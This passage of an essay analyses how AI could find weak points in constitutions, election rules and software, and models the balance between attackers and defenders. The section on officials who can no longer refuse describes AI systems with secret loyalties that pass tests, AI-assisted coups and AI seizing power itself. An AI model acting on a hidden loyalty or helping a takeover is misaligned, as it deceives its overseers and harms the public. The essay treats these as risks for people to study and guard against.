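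A short mandatory delay between the final text and the vote would allow enough time for an automated test and an expert review of the most serious findings. Publishing the results would make it harder for lawmakers to claim that a deliberate favour was an accident. But if they then passed the bill unchanged, tax advisers would have a list of its loopholes.

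## Constitutions and elections: testing the safeguards against abuse of power

Someone who exploits a loophole in a constitution may gain control of the body that would have to close it. A government that fills the courts with its supporters, for example, has little reason to fear a ruling against it. So far people have found and repaired such weaknesses largely without AI.

### The Thuringia Project

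In summer 2023, a year before an election in the east German state of Thuringia, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was rising in the polls. Verfassungsblog, an online forum on constitutional law, began to investigate what an authoritarian party could do there with lawful powers. Zillessen (2025), in *Die vorbereitete Demokratie*, a collection of essays from the project, explains that such parties prefer to act lawfully, or at least appear to. Each step may look harmless, so the danger often becomes clear only when the steps add up.

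The team began with methods that governments had used in places such as Hungary and Poland, and checked whether Thuringia's state law would allow them. They then asked people who worked in the institutions what would happen in practice. For schools, they wanted to know who sets the curriculum, who can dismiss a head teacher and how teachers could resist. Verfassungsblog's *Das Thüringen-Projekt* (2025) reports 140 interviews and about €192,000 in donations.

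In April 2024 the team presented seven recommendations to the state parliament. *Rechtsstaatliche Resilienz in Thüringen stärken* (Beck, Jaschinski and colleagues, 2024) focuses on weaknesses that legislators could repair fairly easily.

| Office or rule | How a party could abuse it | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| State constitutional court | Block new judges with just over a third of the seats | A fallback election that needs a smaller majority |
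| Public broadcasting treaties | End them without asking parliament | Require parliament's consent |
| President of parliament | Allow only the largest party to nominate candidates | State clearly when other parties may nominate |
| Agency for civic education | Close it by government order | Establish it by statute |
| Heads of the police, domestic intelligence and parliament's staff | Replace them without giving a reason | End the power to dismiss them in this way |
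| Government-run consultative referendums | Use them to put pressure on parliament | Rule them out in the constitution |
| Election of the state premier | Exploit the secret ballot and an unclear rule | Vote openly and clarify the rule |

The unclear rule in the last row concerns the third ballot, in which the candidate with the most votes wins. If the only candidate receives 40 votes in favour and 48 against, the rule can be read to mean either that the candidate has won or that the candidate has lost. Beck and colleagues warn that a premier whose election might be struck down in court could hardly govern.

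The new parliament met on 26 September 2024. The AfD was the largest party, and one of its members chaired the session because he was the oldest person elected. He refused to let the other parties vote on changing the nomination rule before parliament chose its president. The state constitutional court ruled against him the next day, and on 28 September parliament changed the rule and elected a Christian Democrat as president. According to Verfassungsblog, events followed its scenario almost exactly, and parliament could have avoided them by changing the rule in time.

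One match is encouraging, but it isn't enough to establish how reliable the method is. Most of the other scenarios require a party in government, and the AfD has remained in opposition. The seven recommendations also didn't address the risk of a party obstructing the committee that selects the state's judges. Verfassungsblog's *We Are Launching the Judicial Resilience Project* reports that the AfD soon used its share of the seats to do this. Thuringia can't appoint judges for life while the committee is paralysed, and many of its current judges will retire in the coming years.

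Four of the seven repairs involve changing the state constitution, which takes a two-thirds majority in parliament. The AfD won 32 of the 88 seats, which left the other parties with 56, three short of that majority. They had enough seats before the election, when the danger still seemed hypothetical to many of them.

### Germany protects its Constitutional Court

Germany's federal parliament acted before anyone had tried to take over the Federal Constitutional Court. Most of the rules about the court were in an ordinary statute, so a simple majority could change them. In a 2019 essay, Verfassungsblog's founder, Maximilian Steinbeis, imagined a new chancellor whose majority adds a third panel to the court's existing two, called senates, to hear every case that threatens the government. According to Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, a constitutional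 amendment passed in December 2024 has ruled out this scenario. The Bundestag, the lower house, approved the amendment by 600 votes to 69, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, agreed the next day.

The amendment mostly moved existing rules into the constitution, where changing them takes two thirds of both houses. According to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024), it was partly a response to attacks on constitutional courts elsewhere in Europe. It also added a way around deadlock. Each house elects half of the judges, and if one fails to fill a seat, the other may now do so.

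| Possible abuse | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a third senate | A simple majority was enough | Needs two thirds of both houses |
| Changing judges' terms or allowing re-election | A simple majority was enough | Needs two thirds of both houses |
| Blocking a new judge with just over a third of the votes | The deadlock could continue indefinitely | The other house can elect the judge, three months after the court nominates candidates |
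| Abolishing the two-thirds vote for electing judges | A simple majority was enough | A simple majority is still enough |

The last row shows a gap that lawmakers left deliberately. If the constitution required a two-thirds vote for each judge, a party with just over a third of the seats could block appointments, and nobody could lower the threshold without that party's help. But the requirement is only in a statute, so a simple majority can abolish it and elect its own candidates. Böckenförde (2024), in *Resilience lite*, cites a former judge of the court who thought the fear of deadlock justified the gap only if there was no other way to break a deadlock. Steinbeis, testifying to the Bundestag, welcomed the protection against court-packing and the way around deadlock, but also called the missing two-thirds rule a serious gap (*Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes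 (20/12977) und des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes*).

The rest of the amendment limits how quickly anyone could use that gap. The Bundestag elects eight of the 16 judges, who serve 12 years, so a hostile majority would fill about three seats in a four-year parliament unless judges left early. State justice ministers had also proposed requiring the Bundesrat's consent for any change to the statute. Böckenförde thinks federal politicians rejected the idea because they didn't want to give the states more power.

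The parties behind the amendment won 414 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag at the February 2025 election, six fewer than two thirds. Had they waited until the new Bundestag convened in March, they would have needed another party's votes to pass it.

### The United States repairs its electoral count

The United States repaired a similar weakness only after a president had tried to exploit it. Each state sends its electoral votes for president to Congress, which counts them at a session chaired by the vice-president. The 1887 law governing this count was convoluted and did not clearly limit what the chair could do. In 2019 the election scholar Edward Foley published a scenario in which a dispute over the 2020 election reached Congress and the two sides disagreed about who had authority to settle it.

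After losing the 2020 election, President Donald Trump pressed Vice-President Mike Pence to reject some states' electoral votes or delay the count. Pence refused. On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol and interrupted the count. Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform Act in December 2022.

The Act limits the vice-president to a ceremonial role, with no power to decide disputes over electoral votes. One senator and one representative used to be able to force a debate on an objection to a state's votes, but an objection now needs the support of a fifth of each house (20 senators and 87 representatives if every seat is filled). At most seven senators voted for any objection in 2021. The Act also sets a deadline for states to certify their results, provides for faster court review, and removes an old provision that state legislatures might have used to appoint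 electors after declaring that an election had "failed".

Congress first used the new rules in January 2025, when Vice-President Kamala Harris presided over the count of electoral votes from the election she had lost. Nobody objected, so the session showed that the procedure works in an ordinary year but did not test it in a dispute.

### What AI could add

A language model could do part of the Thuringia Project's work by reading foreign and local laws and suggesting how a method used in one country might work in another. It would have more trouble replacing the interviews, which gave the team practical knowledge that published sources barely cover. Zillessen adds that the interviews helped prepare the participants. Officials who had thought through how someone could misuse their institution also saw what they could do about it. They would gain less from a machine-written list of weaknesses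 that nobody had discussed with them.

Comparing many constitutions is a more promising use of AI. Verfassungsblog's new project covers the courts of all 16 German states, each of which has its own constitution. A search could check who in each state may dismiss the head of the police without giving a reason. San Francisco's experience with the search system STARA suggests that AI can find powers that a text states explicitly. Weaknesses caused by what a text omits, as with Thuringia's nomination rule, are harder to find.

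AI could also check election procedures for conflicts. Suppose a state must certify its result 20 days after an election, candidates may request a recount until day 18, and a recount takes five days. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but a recount requested on day 18 would finish after the certification deadline. Once someone has written the rules in a formal language, a program can search for every such conflict. Moving one deadline might be enough to fix this one.

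Simulating people's choices is much harder than working out what the rules allow. Given the number of seats and the required majorities, a program can list every decision a party could force or block, but it can't calculate whether a judge or a police chief would obey an improper order. A model asked to predict what Mike Pence would do in January 2021 was probably trained on accounts of what he did, so a correct answer would be weak evidence that it can predict such choices. A fair test would record predictions before a dispute and compare them with the outcome. Establishing an error rate would take many disputes.

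The closest trials with measured results tested ordinary law, not constitutions. Researchers could adapt the method that Liu and colleagues used on ordinary rules by giving a model the German constitutional rules from before the 2024 amendment and checking whether it finds the gaps that the amendment closed. But there are few such amendments and many articles about them, so it would be even harder to tell whether the model had found a gap itself or remembered it from an article.

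### When officials can no longer refuse

AI could also weaken safeguards that depend on people. Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay or alert the public. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), focuses mainly on the risk that a leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with machines.

Suppose a leader's unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten officials, each of whom has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Replacing eight of them with AI systems that always obey raises the chance to 0.8², or 64%. Real officials influence one another, so they may be a weaker safeguard than the 11% figure implies. Davidson and colleagues note that coups often succeed by convincing people that resistance is useless. But AI systems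 that reliably refused unlawful orders would strengthen the safeguard, provided the leader couldn't change their instructions.

The report describes two further dangers. Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally in tests but later serve that person. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover, for example by searching constitutional safeguards for legal weaknesses.

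Cheap AI labour could be dangerous even without a coup. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With enough AI workers, a government could watch far more people or enforce minor rules selectively against its opponents. Some powers may have seemed safe mainly because they took so much work to use, just as small organisations with weak computer security escaped attacks that weren't worth the effort.

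Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no individual controls enough of it to seize power. They also say that government systems should not serve a party's interests, and that developers should share their systems' strategic abilities widely, including with the legislature. They recommend having these protections in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. In April 2025 they judged AI still too limited for that, but models have advanced considerably since then.

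Instructing an AI system to obey the law gives weak protection against someone who abuses lawful powers. The chair of Thuringia's parliament claimed to be applying the rules, and such a system would have had to decide whether he was right. Davidson and colleagues recognise that some legal acts could help a coup and need separate prohibitions. They also acknowledge that it isn't clear how an AI system should interpret a disputed law.

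A powerful leader might remove the protections, though according to the report, some are hard for one person to remove. For instance, a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, and legislators would have reason to resist losing their access to information. Contracts seem the weaker protection, because a government can change suppliers or press for a new law. Having several suppliers may not help if they all rely on the same underlying AI, as the report notes. The manufacturer whose two suppliers bought from one chemical plant had the same problem.

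Secret loyalties may be hard to detect. In an experiment that the report cites, researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. This supports giving auditors deep access, but a developer that wanted to hide a loyalty would have reason to refuse.

The report offers scenarios and makes no claim about how many leaders would attempt such a coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks the AI systems used in an attempt might also take power for themselves, because a person who relied on AI to seize power could not easily use other people to control it.

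### Publishing a weakness before anyone can repair it

People who want to abuse power could use a published list of constitutional weaknesses as a guide. In *Resilience of democracy* (2025), a Robert Bosch Stiftung interview about the Thuringia Project, Steinbeis replies that people can't prevent a worst case unless they know what it is. The methods the project studied were also already public, because governments in Hungary and Poland had used them openly.

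This reply is less convincing for a weakness that an AI system has just discovered and nobody has used. A legislature has to debate and vote on a constitutional repair in public, whereas software developers can write a patch in secret, so keeping the weakness secret can only delay its publication. The best time to publish is when the repair is drafted and a majority could pass it before the next election. Thuringia's parliament had a draft and five months' notice but did not act, so any abuser who read the warning had as much time to prepare as the defenders.

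Publication also makes success difficult to measure. Zillessen hopes that publishing a good scenario will alert people to the danger, so that they prevent it. If the scenario then doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether the warning worked or the danger was never real.

### Deciding what counts as abuse

People who search for abuses of power usually have political opponents, who may regard the search itself as an abuse. In the debate on the German amendment, the AfD's Stephan Brandner accused those backing it of trying to eliminate strong new political forces, according to Brussels Signal (2024). The AfD and the left-wing populist party BSW voted against the amendment.

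This accusation is weak for most of the amendment. The rules on the number of senates and the length of judges' terms were already law, and they bind every party equally. The procedure for getting around deadlock is different because it reduces the power of a large minority. The two-thirds vote exists to make parties agree on judges, and the major parties have long shared out the nominations. As Böckenförde notes, they could give the AfD an occasional nomination too, but they refuse because they fear it would undermine the court from within. That judgement may be sound, but it is political. The candidate still needs two thirds in the other house, so a single governing party can't easily exploit the procedure.

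The Thuringia Project tried to avoid singling out one party. Zillessen says the team studied authoritarian methods in general, and that conservative and left-wing populist parties may also be tempted to use them. But Beck and colleagues call the AfD a clear example of an authoritarian populist party, and its rise made the project urgent. The findings are easier to defend than the choice of subject, because anyone can read a rule and check whether it permits the abuse the project describes.

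Two useful tests of a proposed repair are whether its supporters would still want it if their opponents were in power, and whether the conduct it prevents would make those in office harder to remove. Neither test settles every case. For example, an opposition party that uses its parliamentary rights to demand many inquiries may be holding the government to account or trying to paralyse it. An AI system can reasonably list what a rule permits and who could reverse the result, but people who answer to voters should decide whether to call the conduct abuse.

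### Rules and the willingness to uphold them

Written safeguards can't stop people who are determined to destroy them and have enough support. Böckenförde cites Germany's Weimar Republic, which became a dictatorship despite having one of the most admired constitutions of its time. The Thuringia team argued about this before publishing its recommendations. According to Zillessen, they worried that quick legal repairs would give people a false sense of security. He also warns against treating the constitution as a fortress, because a free democracy has to leave even its opponents some freedom.

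Better rules reduce the courage officials need to uphold a safeguard. Pence had to rely on a disputed reading of an old law to refuse a president, whereas a vice-president in the same position today could point to a plain statement that the office has no such power. Clear rules also help courts act quickly. In Thuringia, the court's decision ended the obstruction within two days because the chair and the other parties obeyed it.

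Rules also matter after an abusive government has left office. Poland's voters removed the Law and Justice party from government in 2023, but the party had filled the constitutional court with its supporters, and Beck and colleagues expected the court to obstruct the next government's reforms. Preventing the capture of the court would have been much easier than reversing it.

Looking for weaknesses can itself make people more willing to resist abuses of power. Zillessen gives the example of Israel, where legal scholars explained the risks of the government's plan to overhaul the courts and helped mobilise protests that temporarily halted it. The Thuringia team ran 67 workshops, some for judges, prosecutors, teachers and journalists, who worked through cases from their own professions. This preparation may outlast any single rule, but it protects institutions only while people staff them.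 If AI systems take over that work, more will depend on what the systems are instructed to refuse and who can change those instructions.

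## Whether defence on a large scale raises attackers' costs

Attackers and defenders can use AI to search for weak points at about the same cost. This could make attacks easier, but it could also let defenders remove so many weak points that attackers have to spend more to find one they can use. Formal models suggest that the first effect can be followed by the second, but the second depends on defenders repairing the weak points they find.

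### More searching helps attackers first

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the balance between offence and defence can change as both sides spend more, although some writers describe it as a fixed ratio. If $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million may not be enough to overcome $2 million. A wall along half a border does little good if an invader can go round it, but doubling its length closes the gap. In 1940 Germany went round the Maginot Line, a chain of French forts. France had not extended it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

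Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has a fixed number of flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find some of them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds any given one with probability *p*. The attacker finds 100*p* of them on average, and the defender has missed a share 1 − *p* of those, which leaves the attacker with

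100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

usable flaws. That is 9 when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 again when it is 0.9. Extra effort helps the attacker at first, because two searchers who each know a few flaws rarely know the same ones. Eventually the defender has found nearly all of them, and little is left for the attacker. This is offensive-then-defensive scaling.

The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of conflict. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship, and the ship fires one interceptor at each, with an 80% chance of a hit. On average, two missiles get through. If both sides fire 100, 20 get through, so the larger exchange is worse for the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every missile's path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

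They give four conditions that together produce the pattern. Full protection at one point must defeat an attack there. A defender who invests enough must be able to protect every point, while one who invests less leaves gaps that an attacker can use. The attack must fail if it is defeated at every point, and do real harm if it succeeds at any point.

### Finding flaws without repairing them

The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice someone has to write a patch and users have to install it. If only a share *f* of the defender's finds are repaired in time, the attacker is left with

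100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*)

usable flaws. This is still a simplification, because it assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find and equally likely to be repaired. But it shows how much depends on repair. With *f* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.9, the attacker has about 74 usable flaws instead of 9. The number peaks when *p* equals 1/(2*f*). Since *p* can't be more than 1, the balance never turns towards the defender unless *f* is above one half.

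The same arithmetic applies to the attacker's costs. In the table below, each side spends $10,000 searching for flaws, and AI lowers the cost of finding one for both.

| Cost of finding one flaw | Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if all are repaired | Attacker's cost for each | Usable flaws if a fifth are repaired | Attacker's cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 9 | $1,111 | 9.8 | $1,020 |
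| $200 | 50 | 25 | $400 | 45 | $222 |
| $111 | 90 | 9 | $1,111 | 73.8 | $136 |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker's cost per usable flaw falls by almost two thirds and then recovers. It would be about $10,000 if each side found 99 of the 100 flaws. If the defender repairs only a fifth of what it finds, the cost keeps falling, so a large search by defenders does little to offset the attackers' cheaper search.

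Actual repair rates vary widely. Project Glasswing could confirm patches for only 12% of its open-source reports, while companies tend to repair their own products faster. Defenders could therefore gain an advantage in a well-maintained browser while attackers continue to gain one in older industrial equipment.

### When an attack stops paying

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask how good a defence must be before an attacker gives up. They focus on attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an assistant reads, but nothing in their formula is specific to AI.

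An attacker and a defender race to find the same flaw. The attacker first sees how strong the defence is and then decides how hard to search. The attacker's side has three quantities: *v* is the value of a break-in for each unit of time it lasts, *r* is how productive the search is, and *c* is the cost of a unit of searching. The defender has two speeds. One, *m*, is the rate at which it finds and removes flaws before an attack. The other, *μ*, is the rate at which it ends a break-in that has already happened. Attacking stops paying when

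*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

Below that threshold, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(*m* × *μ* / threshold). If *v* is 4 and the other parameters are 1, the threshold is 4 and the chance is 50%. The expected time under compromise is that chance divided by *μ*, or half a unit of time.

If AI halves the attacker's search cost and doubles its productivity, while the defender doubles both of its speeds, the threshold rises from 4 to 16 and the product of the defender's speeds rises from 1 to 4. The chance of a break-in stays at 50%, but each break-in ends twice as fast, which halves the expected time under compromise. If the defender doubles only its discovery rate, the chance rises to 65% and the expected time rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

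Faster recovery can therefore deter attacks even when prevention doesn't improve. This matters for a water utility that can't patch its controllers but could learn to switch to manual operation within minutes. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, attacks are very cheap and the defender does best by spending all its extra money on response. Its expected time under compromise is 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 for a defender who could buy only better discovery, and its total cost, including losses, is 4.10 rather than 6.57.

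These figures are illustrative and don't come from real attacks. In the model, complete deterrence can also cost more than the losses it prevents, so a sensible defender may accept some break-ins. The model, like Murphy and Stone's argument about small organisations, applies better to criminals than to states. States may value access to a power grid so highly that no affordable defence would deter them.

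### Does the supply of flaws run out?

Defenders can find nearly everything only if the number of flaws is limited. In 2004 the computer security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that for practical purposes it isn't. Even on a favourable reading, his data suggested that half the flaws in a product would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied in 2005 with cleaner data on one version of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Two statistical models fitted the data, one estimating that only about 4 flaws remained and the other about 11. A later study with more data confirmed that reports of flaws in the old code were becoming rarer, but found that the decline started later and was slower than Ozment's data had indicated.

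Old code can therefore become safer, but programmers keep adding new code. Majumdar and Chavan treat fixed and growing systems separately. Suppose a fixed system has 100 possible attacks, each with at least a 10% chance of discovery in every round of testing, and every repair works and lasts. After 73 rounds, the chance that the defender has blocked them all is at least 95%. If the system keeps growing, the defender eventually blocks any particular attack, but there may always be others still open, and an attacker needs only one of them.

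Defenders can clear flaws with far fewer tests when each repair removes a whole family of them. Suppose each test hits one of 100 flaws at random. Clearing them all takes about 519 tests on average if each repair fixes only the flaw that the test found, but about 29 if the flaws fall into ten families of ten and each repair clears a whole family. Examples of such repairs include rewriting old code in a language that prevents memory errors and section 1092, the broad US rule against tax straddles.

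*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which new flaws arrive continually and wait in a queue for patches. While a flaw is open, each attacker who exploits it attracts others. In the baseline case, the group of attackers using a flaw grows at a rate of 0.15, which is slower than both the defender's discovery rate (0.25) and its spare patching capacity (0.20, the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive). Attackers still exploit each flaw an average of 34 times before the patch is ready.

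The researchers then double the AI capabilities of both sides. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.20, but the discovery rate rises only to 0.50, while the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55. Because the attackers' growth rate now exceeds the discovery rate, the average number of exploits has no upper limit. Most flaws still attract few attackers, but the rare flaws that stay hidden for long attract so many that they dominate the average.

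This result depends heavily on which rates double. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which a flaw attracts attackers, but not the rate at which attackers finish and move on, which is why the growth rate almost quadruples. If attackers also finish twice as fast, the same formula gives about 7 exploits per flaw, far fewer than at the start. If new flaws then arrive twice as fast, the figure returns to 34. Equal progress on both sides can therefore make the outcome far worse, better or no different. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the average stays finite.

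A more dependable lesson is that the slower of two steps, finding flaws and patching them, limits the defence. Cosandal and colleagues find that a defender with a fixed budget does best by keeping the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity. Patching is already the bottleneck in open-source projects, so this result favours spending extra money there on patches. If AI-written code adds flaws faster than maintainers can patch them, the backlog of unpatched flaws will grow indefinitely, however good the search is.

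### Finding the same flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model, attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same ones. If each side finds 10 of 100 flaws, independent searches will have one in common on average, which leaves the attacker with nine after the defender fixes those it found. If the two sides have seven in common, the attacker is left with three.

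Ozment measured how often people independently found the same flaw in Microsoft products. Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft credited outside reporters with finding 182 flaws. In 14 of these (7.7%), two or more people had found the flaw independently before the patch was public. The true rate was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every later report and most patches took only a few months, which left little time for a second discovery. However, attackers may search differently from people who report flaws to Microsoft.

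Ozment suggests that people find the same flaws partly because they use similar tools. AI could make this much more common if attackers and defenders use the same few models. Other people patched some of the Glasswing flaws before Anthropic reported them, which confirms that separate searches can find the same flaws but doesn't show how often attackers find the ones defenders do.

The gap in ability between the defender's AI and the attacker's also matters. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a defender's AI that finds a million possible ways into a system and an attacker's AI that finds a thousand. If both find them at random, the attacker needs just one that the defender missed, but if the defender's AI finds everything the attacker's does, the attacker gets nothing. Real systems probably fall between these two cases.

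Finding the same flaws as an attacker helps a defender little unless the defender also repairs them. Suppose both sides find the same 90 of 100 flaws and the defender repairs a fifth of those. The attacker has 72 usable flaws left, compared with about 74 if each side had found 90 independently.

### Patches as information for attackers

A patch shows what the programmer changed, and so where the flaw was. In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI tool designed to analyse patches and generate exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Skilled people have long been able to do this by hand. If software can do it in hours, users have much less time to install a patch safely.

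The table illustrates the effect with invented figures. It gives the number of days an average user is unprotected while attackers have a working exploit, assuming that users install the patch at a steady rate.

| Time for half of users to install the patch | Time for attackers to build an exploit | Average exposure per user |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 22 days |
| 30 days | 3 days | 40 days |
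| 7 days | 3 days | 7.5 days |

When attackers develop exploits faster, exposure nearly doubles, but installing patches faster more than offsets the increase. Lohn notes that installing patches has usually taken much longer than writing them. Organisations worry that an update will interrupt a service or break another program, as happened in 2024 when a faulty security update grounded airlines. AI that helps them test updates quickly may therefore protect them more than AI that writes patches faster.

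Rescorla concluded, more radically, that looking for flaws and publishing them does more harm than good. If attackers would rarely have found a flaw themselves, publishing a patch mostly serves to reveal it to them. The figures in the table can be used to test this argument. When users install patches slowly and attackers develop exploits quickly, publishing a patch exposes the average user for 40 days. If attackers have a 7.7% chance of finding the flaw without publication, staying silent is worse only if they could then use it for more than about 17 months. If their chance is 50%, 81 days is enough.

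The argument therefore depends on how often attackers find the same flaws and how long they can use one before somebody notices. Rescorla thought a flaw would not stay secret for long, because attackers would eventually use it against a closely watched system. That is less likely when they use it sparingly, as spies do. AI also weakens his case by making attackers more likely to find the flaw anyway. Publishing patches still seems right for most flaws, and the case for it is much stronger where users install them quickly.

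### Attackers who adapt and choose their targets

A defence can lose much of its effect once attackers know about it, a loss that Bono (2026) calls the "adversarial discount" in *The Adversarial Discount*. For example, attackers may work on avoiding detection if a company is good at detecting intruders, or flood it with false alerts if it is good at sorting through real ones. Suppose a defence lowers the chance of a break-in from 50% to 20%. In Bono's formula, attackers who halve the defence's effectiveness raise the chance to 29%. If AI also makes their attacks one and a half times as potent, the chance rises to about 38%.

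The loss grows as the defender invests more, because attackers have more reason to study a widely used defence. This makes Garfinkel and Dafoe's model look too optimistic about products that detect attacks. The effect matters less for patches, because a correct patch removes the flaw and attackers have to find another.

Bono mainly proposes sharing warning signs across routes of attack. Attackers can enter a large organisation by many routes, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and its staff have to split their attention among them. Bono divides how much a little more attacking raises the chance of a break-in by how much a little more defending lowers it. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for a single route. With ten routes and no sharing, it rises to 5. With sharing, it falls to 0.9 if signs of an attack on one route are half as useful on the others, and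 to 0.5 if they are fully useful everywhere.

Shared warnings help least against attacks through a supplier. Once attackers have compromised a supplier's software, they can reach its customers automatically, and warnings help only to detect what they do next. Shared defences can also fail together. Lohn warns that if a few AI systems protect most organisations, a weakness in one could expose all its users at once. Developers could reduce that risk by having the systems vary their methods.

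Attackers also choose whom to attack. Bono assumes they pick the target with the highest expected gain, which may not be the weakest one. A 40% chance of taking $50,000 from a clinic is worth $20,000, while a 5% chance of taking $2 million from a bank is worth $100,000, so they attack the bank. If the bank cuts its risk to 0.5%, the expected gain there falls to $10,000 and the clinic becomes the better target. The bank's spending has protected the bank but moved the attack to an organisation less able to cope. Defence raises attackers' costs across society only if it also protects the alternative targets.

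Lohn reviewed nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, and considered how AI might affect each. The table gives six of the 18.

| Feature of cyber conflict | Who benefits | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders configure their own systems | Defenders | Small organisations could be as well configured as large ones |
| Defenders can use their own powerful computers | Defenders | Intruders may have to use smaller models to avoid detection |
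| An attack takes many steps | Defenders | Faster attacks give less warning, though one slow step can still delay them |
| Attackers need only one success | Attackers | They can make many more attempts |
| Defenders must keep services running | Attackers | Better testing could make updates safer |
| Many organisations use the same software | Attackers | AI could repeat one mistake everywhere, or add variety |

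The third and fourth rows have opposing effects. Suppose an attacker has to pass four barriers and has a 20% chance at each, so one attempt succeeds 0.16% of the time. A hundred independent attempts give a 15% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give 80%. A fifth barrier of the same strength would cut that 80% to 27%. More attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attack and shut down the computers used in it.

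Lohn concludes that AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, with no single overall answer, and calls the individual judgements preliminary. The survey is most useful for checking the models, which leave out most of these features.

### What attackers have done so far

Attackers now exploit flaws faster. Confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed, serious flaws rose from 71 cases in 2024 to 146 in 2025, according to the security company Rapid7's *The Attack Cycle is Accelerating* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* adds that the median time between a flaw being published and being added to the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Part of that drop could be due to officials updating the list more quickly.

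Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Attackers began exploiting serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure. Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited flaws, 34 of which attackers could use without a password or any action by the victim. At that rate, the total for a full year would be 172. That would be a smaller increase from 2025 than the increase from 2024 to 2025, although the two counts may not use the same definition.

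These figures don't show that AI caused the change. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the quarter involved practical use of AI, and people still chose the targets. Rapid7's head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, told reporters that AI has caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws, but that a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". The 8% may be too low, since investigators often can't tell how an attacker wrote an exploit. Rapid7's doubts about AI's role still carry some weight, because it sells security services and so has a reason to stress danger.

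In May 2026 Google identified what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the attackers had planned to use it widely and that Google's discovery may have prevented this. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the attackers' own mistakes probably also hindered the plan, and that the software now has a patch.

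A more successful attack used flaws that were already public. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop and run exploits against office printing software. The agents took control of the first victim's system in under four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. The campaign gives more reason to worry about slow installation of patches than about zero-days.

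Overall, the evidence fits the early part of offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which searching for weak points has become easy but repair has not caught up. It also fits other explanations, such as better-organised criminals. Google, which sells security services, expects the same sequence. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) predicts that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, after a "critical window of risk". Nobody has shown how long that period will last.

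The price of a usable flaw would measure attackers' costs more directly than the number of attacks would. If large-scale defence works, brokers should pay more for zero-days in well-maintained products, while prices for flaws in neglected products stay low or fall. Prices also depend on demand, and brokers publish few of them, but a lasting increase would be good evidence that attackers' costs were rising.

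### Which parts apply to grids, suppliers and laws

Most failures in power grids and supply chains involve no attacker. Storms don't shift to weaker targets after a repair, so the repair keeps its full value against them, and they can't exploit weak points that have been found but not yet repaired. A repair that pays for itself by preventing accidental failures is therefore worth making whether AI turns out to favour attackers or defenders.

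Defenders can check nearly all the combinations of failures that a deliberate attack on a grid could cause, at least for pairs of failures. But new lines take so long to build that the share repaired in time, *f*, is likely to stay well below one half for years. Meanwhile, keeping detailed grid maps secret makes weak points harder for attackers to find, though such secrecy is harder to maintain with open-source software. Restoring power faster also helps, because it raises *μ* in Majumdar and Chavan's model, which makes each attack less rewarding.

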